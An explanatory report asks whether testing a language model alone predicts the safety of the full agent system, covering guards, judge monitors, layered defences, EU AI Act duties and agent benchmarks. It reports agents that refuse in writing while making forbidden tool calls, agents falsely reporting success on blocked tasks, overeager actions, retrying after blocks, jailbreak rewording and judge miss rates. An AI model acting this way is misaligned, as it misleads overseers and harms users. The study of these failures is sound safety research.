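# Does testing the language model alone predict the safety of the whole agent system?

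## What is tested: the model, its guards and the whole system

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, sending messages, running programs or spending money. It uses the result of each action to choose the next step. The model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs tools to act. Tools are programs that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them. Developers usually also add written instructions, a memory and one or more guards. A guard is any part outside the model that inspects inputs, plans or actions and can stop or change them. Here, "model" means the trained language model alone, and "agent system" means the model together with its tools, instructions, memory, guards and environment, as someone runs it.

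Safety tests often examine the model alone. This is practical for developers because one model goes into many products, and testing it once costs less than testing each product. Harm, however, comes from the agent system. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a study of agent security incidents, describes how a system can be unsafe even when one of its parts is sound. A model's refusal achieves little if another component exposes an unsafe tool, and a secure container fails if an authorised proxy leads out of it. To find out how well a test of one part predicts the safety of the whole system, one has to compare results for both.

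### One invoice, from request to payment

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to pay the printer's invoice for March. The parts of this example have counterparts in real products, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several of them for Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

The agent opens the mailbox and reads the invoice. Text from outside can carry a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to make the agent act against its user. An input classifier scans the text for such instructions before the model receives it. The classifier in Claude Code attaches a warning to suspicious text rather than deleting it, so the protection depends on whether the model heeds the warning.

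The model now has the request, its instructions, perhaps a memory of earlier payments, and the invoice. It produces a tool call to pay a specific amount to a specific account. This call can be wrong even if no attacker is involved. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal further than the user would approve. Confusing two suppliers with similar names would be a mistake, and paying the printer's whole overdue balance without being asked would be overeager.

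The next layer in this example is a rule layer, which applies fixed written rules without consulting a model. It might approve small payments to known suppliers, refuse payments abroad and send everything else on for further checks. The rules therefore also determine what the later guards check. Claude Code, for example, allows file reads, and edits inside the user's project, without further checks. When a user turns on auto mode, the software suspends the broadest standing permissions the user had granted, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the next guard.

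That next guard is a judge, a language model that other software asks for a verdict. The judge in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out the agent's prose and everything the tools returned. This keeps the agent from arguing its way to approval and keeps hostile text away from the judge. However, a judge designed this way cannot compare the account number in the payment with the one on the invoice, because the invoice is a tool output. If the judge blocks the action, the agent learns the reason and may look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops and turns to a human.

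Tool permissions apply last. The firm's credentials may let the agent prepare a transfer but not release it, or release it only up to a daily limit, and the bank may reject a transfer to an account that does not exist. The payment takes effect only when the money leaves. Similarly, in a robot, a spoken request passes through a planner and its guards to a controller, which limits speed, force or position regardless of the planner's output. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, expect such a force limit for a humanoid robot among frail people in a care home.

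Guards also differ in what they were trained to do. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a checker for agents' tool calls, points out that Llama Guard, a well-known classifier, grew out of content moderation. Its verdict on a command that erases a disk depends on the surrounding text rather than on the command being irreversible. *ToolSafe* (2026) likewise says that moderation guards in general handle static text well but struggle with the risks of tool calls.

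### Component tests, system tests and three kinds of prediction

A component test examines one part by itself. The tester may put harmful requests to the model in chat and count refusals, or give a guard a fixed set of harmful and harmless actions to sort. A system test runs the assembled agent system and scores what happens in its environment, which for the invoice means checking where the money went. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) comes close to a system test. It pairs user requests with simulated tool responses and tests agents on six models, with and without guards. The guards beat safety instructions alone by 2.8 to 7.7 points across the six models and recovered about a fifth of the failures. The simulated responses limit how far one can trust such a result, because a simulated bank rejects only what its programmer anticipated.

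The claim that a component test "predicts" the system can mean three things. It can mean that both tests rank models in the same order, which is enough for a firm choosing between two models. It can mean that the failure rates agree, which an insurer would need. Or it can mean that the same cases fail in both tests, which an engineer needs in order to know what a new guard should catch. If the same cases fail, the rates agree too, and if the rates agree for every model, so does the ranking. But the same ranking doesn't imply the same rates, and the same rates don't imply that the same cases fail. A model that fails on 8 of 100 tasks in chat may fail on 8 different ones as an agent.

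McDermid and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, show how much depends on the choice of meaning. Their field sometimes sets targets of at most one unsafe failure per million operations, while in tests of language models, attempts to break the safety training succeed in tens of percent of cases. If that figure were a forecast of accidents, it would rule out almost any use. They don't read it that way, because the gap between it and an acceptable risk depends on the context of use, which the model tests largely leave out.

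### The chain rule

For harm that comes about through a forbidden action, the path of the invoice translates into a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(not stopped, given an attempt) × P(effect, given that it was not stopped)

P(attempt) is the attempt rate, the share of runs in which the model tries a forbidden action, whether or not anything stops it. The middle term is the guards' combined miss rate. The last term depends on permissions and outside conditions, such as the daily limit, the bank's own checks and whether the account exists. The product is the effect rate, the share of runs in which the forbidden action takes effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar division in its experiments on simulated financial transactions, with separate scores for the model's text, the actions it attempts and the actions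 that take effect.

The equation follows from probability theory and does not assume that the parts are independent. It holds exactly when all three terms come from the same agent system, but it may not hold when a tester takes them from different sources.

A model test estimates only the attempt rate, and often in the wrong setting, because a chat has no payment tool to misuse. For three of the models in *RAIL Guard* (2026), safety in text gave little indication of how safely the model called tools. A guard test estimates the miss rate, often on attempts made by a different model or written by a programmer. In Anthropic's tests, its judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the system and 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two sets also contain different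 kinds of harm, so the gap can't be attributed to synthetic data alone. Even so, using 5.7% in the equation for the real sessions would have understated the risk by a factor of roughly three.

The same measurements show that a second check can raise the miss rate. Anthropic's judge works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, then a slower stage reasons about only the flagged actions and can release them. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to the 17% already mentioned. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer wrong blocks to keep the product usable. The result is a clear gain for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but the company concedes that it is arguably a step back for people who now review every action carefully.

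Retries also complicate the calculation. If a guard misses 10% of harmful actions and a blocked agent tries three times, at least one try gets through in 27% of such runs, assuming the misses are independent. *ToolSafe* notes that some tests score a guard on single steps and others on whole runs. These methods can give very different results for the same guard, and only the whole-run figure should be used in calculations about whole runs.

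What all this can do to a comparison of models is easiest to see with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model attempts harm | 20% | 5% |
| Attempts that pass the guard | 10% | 60% |
| Passed actions that take effect | 50% | 50% |
| Runs that end in harm | 1% | 1.5% |

Tested alone, Model B looks four times safer than Model A, but in the agent system it does 50% more harm. Model B does more harm whenever the guard misses its attempts more than four times as often as Model A's, which here means missing more than 40% of them. A gap that large is plausible. Guard developers tune their product on attempts they have already collected, and if safety training removes a model's crude attempts first, the remaining ones will look more like ordinary work. Anthropic's account of its judge's errors is consistent with this. In most of the misses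 its staff examined, the judge had identified the dangerous action but wrongly counted something the user said as consent.

### Defence in depth

Engineers used layered protections long before there were AI agents. The term "defence in depth" comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches (Wellock, 2016). Reactor designers adopted the idea in the 1950s. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) quotes an official 1957 study, according to which the destruction of a reactor core would endanger nobody "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

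She also separates three properties that people easily confuse. Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do, independence means that the pumps have separate pipes and stand in separate rooms, and diversity means that one runs on electricity and another on steam. Two copies of the same judge would give an agent system redundancy but very little independence or diversity. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of defence, from sound construction to emergency response outside the plant, and calls their independence a key element. It singles out fires, floods and earthquakes because they can both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

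The best-known picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted a "person approach", which blames individuals for lapses, with a "system approach", which looks at working conditions and builds defences against the errors that people will make anyway. He drew the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. According to Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, the picture took about ten years to develop and owes much to the direct influence of John Wreathall. In the usual reading, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* sets out, the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. This fits human lapses and equipment faults better than prompt injection, where an attacker looks for holes that already line up.

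*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-event model. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a more basic objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that chains of failures miss a whole type of accident. When the Mars Polar Lander came down in 1999, its landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, as the engineers expected. The software took the signal for a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though every part worked. Leveson concludes that safety emerges from the interactions of a system's parts. One can measure how reliably a valve opens, but calling it "safe" is meaningless without knowing the plant. The current policy dispute over testing AI models is about much the same issue.

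An agent can pay an invoice twice in this way. The bank's reply arrives late, and the agent follows its instruction to retry after an error. The rule layer allows the second payment because the supplier is known and the sum is small, and the judge allows it because the owner requested the payment. The chain rule covers this case only if the tester thought to list a second payment as forbidden. Leveson also warns that improving one part can make the whole worse, and the switch from Model A to Model B is an example. Her strictest statement, that nobody can assess the safety of a component in isolation, goes further than the chain rule requires. If guards missed every model's attempts at the same rate, and the passed actions took effect equally often, attempt rates measured in the right setting would rank agent systems correctly. McDermid and colleagues report that car makers have a procedure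 for analysing a part out of context, but that it is difficult in practice because the analyst has to consider every possible use of the part.

Test results for one part of a system can differ from the behaviour of the whole in three ways. One is masking, in which guards keep visible harm low although the model still attempts it often. Model A causes harm in 1% of runs with its guard, but would cause harm in 10% if someone reused it without a guard.

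Layers have coinciding misses when they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful actions let 1% through if their misses are unrelated and 10% if their misses are identical. Only testing the guards together can show where a given system falls between the two. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe an airliner out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each engine. McDermid and colleagues expect similar shared failures when one AI model guards another, unless the two were trained on different data.

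Compounding occurs when one layer's action makes another layer more likely to fail or makes the consequences of its failure worse. (Anthropic uses "compound" in the opposite sense, to mean that two guards are harder to pass together than separately.) In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Dulac and colleagues find a human version of this pattern in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted a second O-ring to hold if the first failed, but the failure of the first led the second to fail too.

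## The claim that safety is not a property of the model

Leveson's view is that nobody can call a valve safe without knowing the plant. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They object to the assumption, which they find almost everywhere in the field, that safety is a property of the model itself. In their view, companies rely on this assumption when they attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (red teaming), and lawmakers rely on it when they look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

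### The argument from missing context

Their main example is the phishing email, which lures its reader to a malicious web page. The email mentions a deadline and asks for a click, as many honest emails do. Only the linked page is malicious, and a fraudster can ask a model to write the email without showing it the page. The harm therefore depends on context that the model doesn't have and that further training can't supply. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary marketing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

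One can restate this as a comparison of costs. Suppose that among requests that look alike to the model a share p is malicious, that helping with a malicious one does harm h, and that helping with an honest one brings benefit b. Refusing them all pays only if

p × h > (1 − p) × b

If one request in a thousand for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster, refusing is worthwhile only if a phishing email does more than 999 times as much harm as an honest email does good. The inequality fits the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. For sexual images of children, p is practically 1, so the model should refuse whatever the context. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent at first, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile, which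 amounts to saying that b is small.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because p is tiny and h is enormous. If h were a million times b, refusing would be better once more than about one request in a million was malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that the model adds little to h, because the information is already on the internet and the difficult steps are obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. That judgement is about the models of early 2024, and it might not hold for more capable ones.

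The essay deals mainly with misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies in many cases of accidents and prompt injection, "though less strongly", but they don't develop that part. The difference between misuse and these other cases matters for agents, because an agent often has more context than a chat model. In the invoice example, the invoice is in the model's context but not in that of an outside defence such as a judge like the one in Claude Code. Neither has the information to determine whether the owner has already paid by cheque.

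Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. Defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model. Assessors should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. They reported that openly released models added little marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual intimate images, though this result has little bearing on today's models. Red teams should give early warning of what attackers can do with the newest models, rather than ask whether anyone can misuse a model, since someone always can. Third parties should lead that work, because a developer that builds the strongest possible attack may discover a danger it can't fix and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

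### The reply, and the case for testing models

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with several of these points but rejected the general rule. He argues that some safety measures belong at the model and others at the system or the deployment setting. He would place each measure wherever it works best between training and use, which he says takes skill and careful consideration to determine, and he finds blanket statements that exclude either level unhelpful. The inequality above helps to apply this criterion. Measures belong at the model where nearly every request of a kind is malicious or a single success would be catastrophic, and at later stages where honest and malicious requests look the same and the harm is moderate. On this reading, the original essay already accepts part of O'Keefe's case through its exceptions. A reader who teaches law objected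 along similar lines in the comments on AI as Normal Technology, pointing out that governments regulate how safe aircraft and medicines are in ordinary use even though people can misuse them too.

A test of the model could help to predict harm even if safety is not a property of the model. A tyre, for example, isn't safe or unsafe by itself, but its grip on a wet road helps to predict how often the cars that use it will skid.

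The case for testing models rests largely on how developers distribute them. Thousands of products can run on one model, so a flaw in it can reach them all, and one correction can help them all. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, concede that one general attack technique can make many products vulnerable. The developer also has the model before anyone else and can still retrain it or hold it back, whereas tests of the products come later, if at all. But tests before release miss some problems. OpenAI reported in 2026 that limited, monitored use inside the company had exposed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed in a model built for long autonomous work. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen and strengthened the safeguards before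 restoring access.

The strongest argument for testing the model itself comes from released weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without any guard, so system tests of the developer's own product have little bearing on what other people run. But release also undermines some model tests. The Scale AI roadmap notes that someone with the weights can usually break the model's safeguards with a little further training. A refusal rate measured before release therefore doesn't hold for such a user. The model's capabilities are harder to change, so for released weights the argument favours tests of capability over tests of behaviour.

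McDermid and colleagues describe an "inability" safety argument, which relies only on the claim that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If that is true, the chain rule gives a probability of zero for this kind of harm, whatever guards and permissions surround the model. They question how strong such an argument can be while nobody fully understands the models. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes the opposite extreme in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026). If engineers build a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", it hardly matters how clever the model is. Most agents lie between these extremes, because the model can do harm and its tools permit some of it. For these agents, *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, recommends combining controls on training data, the trained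 model and the running system, since each fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

### From the model to its setting

The Scale AI roadmap bases a programme for red teams on the argument that safety depends on context. It distinguishes the model from the product, which is an application built for some use, and from the system, which adds monitoring, engineering staff, users and surroundings. This "system" is broader than an agent system because it includes the people who monitor accounts and can ban a user.

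The roadmap recommends that red teams start from a product safety specification, which lists what a particular product must not do. A tool for novelists may allow scenes that a maths tutor for children should not, so the same refusal rate can be too high for one and too low for the other. Testers should then describe a realistic attacker's goals, access and number of attempts before the operator reacts. Agents can also cause harm by combining steps that are harmless on their own. Saving a sensitive image and sending an email may each be fine, but a tester who scored them separately would miss the harm of emailing that image to the wrong person.

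Some defences exist only at the level of the system. A monitor can evaluate a whole run instead of one reply, or find the few accounts that send a large share of harmful requests, and engineers can repair a safeguard soon after it fails. These measures suit harm that accumulates over many requests, but they come too late when one response can cause a catastrophe. In those cases, Wang, Knight and colleagues still consider it critical that the model refuses the request.

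The roadmap recommends testing safeguards separately as well as in conditions like those of deployment, since a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. If an external classifier rejects the same harms as the model, or misses the same ones, adding it may bring no benefit. The roadmap also shows that a reported failure rate depends on which attacks the red team runs. A team that makes one successful attack and stops will report 100%, while a team that adds 99 unsuccessful attacks will report 1% for the same model. For the same reason, a red team's success rate can't serve as the attempt rate in the chain rule unless its mix of requests resembles the mix in actual use. The roadmap argues for these priorities but doesn't test whether they reduce harm.

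McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety. Developers measure the model's capabilities, run red-team exercises and refine it in response. Work on the system in its context of use is "downstream" safety, in which engineers start with a hazard in a particular place, trace the faults that could cause it and design controls. A humanoid robot that needs a force limit in a care home may, in a factory, mainly need a switch that lets maintenance staff disable its autonomy before they approach, and a test of the model alone would not reveal that difference.

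McDermid and colleagues still want downstream engineers to use upstream results. Researchers know, for example, that models can fail when conditions differ from those in training. Engineers working on a self-driving car would then ask whether differences between French and German road signs would lead to unsafe driving. The model test would show them what to examine, but they would still have to analyse the risk in context. McDermid and colleagues call linking model tests to this analysis a research problem, so their proposal describes how the two kinds of work could fit together more than how they do now. They would divide supervision in the same way. A maritime agency would judge a voyage planner built on a language model, and a national AI regulator would advise the agency and watch for failures that could affect many sectors at once.

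### How EU law divides the work

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between models and systems. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with systems, and the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that such additions face a wider difficulty, because policymakers developed many regulatory tools for single-task AI and some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for general-purpose AI.

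The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and inform the firms that build on it about its capabilities and limits, unless the model has a free and open-source licence. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives details. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers providers of such models "and not AI systems", but also sets out a principle of contextual risk assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must match their evaluations to the model's expected use, for instance by giving it tools and scaffolding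 (software that lets it work through a task in steps).

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), lists what these evaluators should have access to, including model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. An evaluation under the Code can therefore come close to a system test. But the developer or the evaluator chooses the tools, and the guards may be off, so the evaluation measures what the model could do in an agent rather than how a customer's agent will behave.

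Under the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk systems include safety components of products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, and software for sensitive decisions about people, such as sorting job applications. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the finished system before it goes on the market.

| | General-purpose model with systemic risk | High-risk AI system |
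|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The model's provider | The system's provider |
| What the tests cover | The model; under the Code, with tools suited to its expected use | The finished system, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance for its intended purpose |
| When the duties apply | Since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
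| Available guidance | The voluntary Code; no harmonised standard | One harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026 |

The later dates come from an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The duties for listed high-risk uses would otherwise have begun to apply six days later. The European Parliament briefing gives missing standards as one reason for the delay. It adds that the Code doesn't give signatories the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, although the Commission presents it as a practical tool for compliance. The amendment also expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

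The provider of the agent system must therefore test the assembled agent, but only if its use is high-risk. As of early December 2026, that duty is still a year away. Paying invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act does not require anyone to test the invoice agent as a whole, although other laws or a contract might. If the owner starts using the same agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, a small firm could become responsible for tests it has no means of running. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that deployers take on the provider's duties when they repurpose another firm's system for a high-risk use, and also when they rebrand or substantially modify one.

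The Act's rules on incidents show how poorly its rules for systems and its rules for models can fit together. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers defined a "serious incident" with systems in mind and didn't adapt the definition when they added the model rules that rely on it. An incident counts only if it results in harm such as a death, serious damage to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. Read literally, the definition leaves out harmful attempts that a guard stops in time, however often the model makes them.

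### What each side should expect to find

Narayanan and Kapoor's position implies different empirical predictions from O'Keefe's, although neither side framed its position as a prediction. They differ even though Narayanan and Kapoor don't call model tests useless and O'Keefe doesn't call them sufficient.

If harm depends mainly on context, the same model should cause harm at very different rates in different products, and those rates should vary more than the rates of different models in one product. If the model matters more, the reverse should be true. The context view also implies that the safety ranking of models should change with the tools, instructions and guards around them. A buyer who relies on model tests needs the safer model in chat to remain the safer one with tools, and there is already some evidence that refusals in chat fail to carry over.

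The two sides also have reason to expect different results from guards. Defences outside the model can provide most of the system's safety only if they catch what the model lets through. Someone who puts more weight on the model would expect the guard and the model to fail on the same cases more often, especially where the guard is itself a language model, and would expect harm to rise sharply wherever a guard is missing.

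Both sides would agree that a capability test had failed if a developer found before release that a model couldn't carry out some dangerous task, but a later product built on that model could. Supporters of model tests expect this to happen in very few products. Those who stress context expect new tools, longer runs or cooperation with other models to bring out abilities that the test missed.

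## The same request in chat and with tools

Giving a model the same harmful request in chat and as an agent directly tests whether its refusals carry over. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) ran this test in 2024 on agents that operate a web browser, as reported in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. Their test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful tasks, such as writing a defamatory post or repeatedly clicking on an advertisement to defraud the advertiser. Each task has a chat version with the same aim. For example, one chat request is for a blackmail message, while in the browser version the agent must write the message and send it to a given address. Most tasks ran on imitation websites to avoid harming anyone.

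The gap was especially large for GPT-4o, which complied with 12% of the plain requests in chat, while the browser agent built on it attempted 74% of the tasks. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed least, and their agents attempted 11% and 10%. When team members reworded the requests to overcome refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and an agent built on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted 63. These models are long out of date, but later researchers followed up on a behavior seen in the logs, where some agents wrote that they couldn't help with a request and then carried on with it.

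### Written refusals alongside forbidden calls

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) developed a measure of this behaviour. In February 2026 they tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five mock tools and access to invented personal data. In each field, seven scenarios contained a forbidden request, some made plainly and others with a false identity or a made-up emergency, and two others contained a legitimate request. The researchers also varied the wording, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the degree of enforcement, and ran each combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable data points, 13,533 of them from the harmful scenarios.

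Fixed rules compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the agent's final message. A run counts as a GAP case if

the final message refuses and reveals no protected data, **and** the agent made at least one forbidden call.

A model can have a GAP rate of zero because it never acts against its own refusals or because it never refuses. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore use the share of runs without a forbidden call as their main measure of safety. The table gives both measures for the harmful scenarios. The neutral system prompt contained no safety advice. The safety-reinforced prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised and to explain any refusal, and the tool-encouraging prompt told it to call tools proactively.

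| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Range (points) | GAP cases under the same three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 2%, 1%, 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 21%, 7%, 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 4%, 5%, 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 4%, 7%, 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 8%, 6%, 9% |
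| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 7%, 4%, 8% |

Changing a few sentences in the system prompt thus shifted each model's results by 21 to 57 points, even with the same tools. On the context view, such changes should matter more than the choice of model. Claude is evidence against this, since it stayed well ahead under every prompt. The other five models fit this view better. Changing the prompt shifted each of their results by 29 to 57 points, while the best and worst of the five were 12 to 35 points apart under any one prompt. Their order also changed, with GPT-5.2 the safest of the five under the safety-reinforced prompt and second to last under the tool-encouraging one.

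Even with the safety-reinforced prompt, the model refused in writing but also made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful runs under that prompt. This happened with all six models, and almost half of these runs came from the legal scenarios.

Someone who reads only the agent's replies needs a different figure, the share of refusals that come with a forbidden tool call. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) calculated it from the published data in *Rollout Cards*. Of 4,855 runs with a safe reply, 1,002 (21%) contained a forbidden call. The share ranged from 1% for Claude with the safety-reinforced prompt to 79% for GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging prompt.

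Other researchers have measured the reverse, the share of tool calls that come with a refusal. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models in five languages on openly unethical workplace requests. In about 9% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it carried out the harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. That figure is approximate because the judge that labelled the cases often confused plain compliance with compliance under protest. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages. Of the calls these models made in response to harmful requests, 34% came with a refusal.

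Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. In the GAP benchmark, the tool calls come before the final message, so an agent may have fetched a patient's file, recognised that it shouldn't pass the file on, and refused. Reading the file may already break the rules, but the person asking learns nothing from it. If the tool call had made a payment instead, a refusal afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

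The GAP benchmark also has no separate chat test, because the refusal and the tool call come from the same run with tools. It shows how far one can trust an agent's account of its own conduct, but not whether a chat test predicts that conduct.

### Blocking calls without reducing attempts

Cartagena and Teixeira ran the scenarios with no rule layer, with one that only kept a log, and with one that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool outputs. The blocking layer had no detectable effect on the share of runs in which a model attempted something forbidden. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 percentage points, although the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 10 to 13 points. The blocking layer did reduce the share of runs in which protected data reached the reply after a forbidden call. With the neutral prompt, that share fell for all six models,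 with drops ranging from 6 points for Claude to 31 for GLM.

In terms of the chain rule, the attempt rate stayed roughly the same while the effect rate fell, which is masking. But the experiment could hardly have detected deterrence, because a model learned of the rule layer only when the layer blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as having a forbidden attempt. Detecting deterrence would have required telling models about the rule layer in advance or counting further attempts after a block. Cartagena and Teixeira leave behaviour after a block to future work, but mention that some models stopped, others tried different tools, and a few reported success on tasks that the rule layer had prevented.

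The result is still useful for measuring the parts separately. If a guard that the model isn't told about leaves the first attempt unchanged, an attempt rate measured without the guard remains valid after someone installs it, at least within the precision of this experiment. The same may not hold when the model acts on the assumption that a guard exists. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow good security practice, but then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether to allow them. The rule layer was active and blocked the requests. In a system without such controls, the model would have relied on protection that didn't exist. A keyword-based classification found some form of this pattern, acknowledging a risk and then acting anyway, in 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs without active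 enforcement, a count that Cartagena and Teixeira treat as exploratory.

### Does a refusal in chat predict safe tool use?

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to similar requests in chat and with tools, a comparison the GAP benchmark lacks. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and are grouped into matched triples. Each triple contains a chat request, a similar request to a model with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the triples are harmful and half are benign. The researchers tested five open models and used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

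Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = harmful requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all harmful requests refused in chat

The denominator of conditioned divergence includes only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't get a high value just by refusing few requests there. Without added pressure, conditioned divergence ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Qwen. Pressure raised it to 66% for Qwen and by 6 points for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models. A system prompt that reinforced safety lowered it for every model, to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen.

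The last column of the following table is calculated from the other three and doesn't appear in the paper. It shows how often a model made an unsafe call on requests that it had *not* refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools | Unsafe calls, if refused in chat | Unsafe calls, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 52% | 62% |
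| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 29% | 41% |

These figures allow a check of all three meanings of "predict": the same ranking, the same rates and the same failing cases. From safest to least safe, the chat test ranks the models as Llama, Qwen, Command R, Gemma, Mistral. The test with tools ranks them as Command R, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings as a number from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, then

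ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The rank differences, in table order, are 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132 ÷ 120 = −0.1. Choosing among these models by their chat refusals would therefore have worked about as well as choosing at random.

This coefficient is a new calculation from the published rates, and Gupta and colleagues don't report it. It is weak evidence because it covers only five models, and with so few, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would pass the usual test of statistical significance. The coefficient also depends on which experiment's rates are used. In the paper's later experiments, Llama's unsafe rate before any intervention is between 45% and 61% instead of 29%, and using the rates from the experiment with the 61% figure gives a correlation of −0.6.

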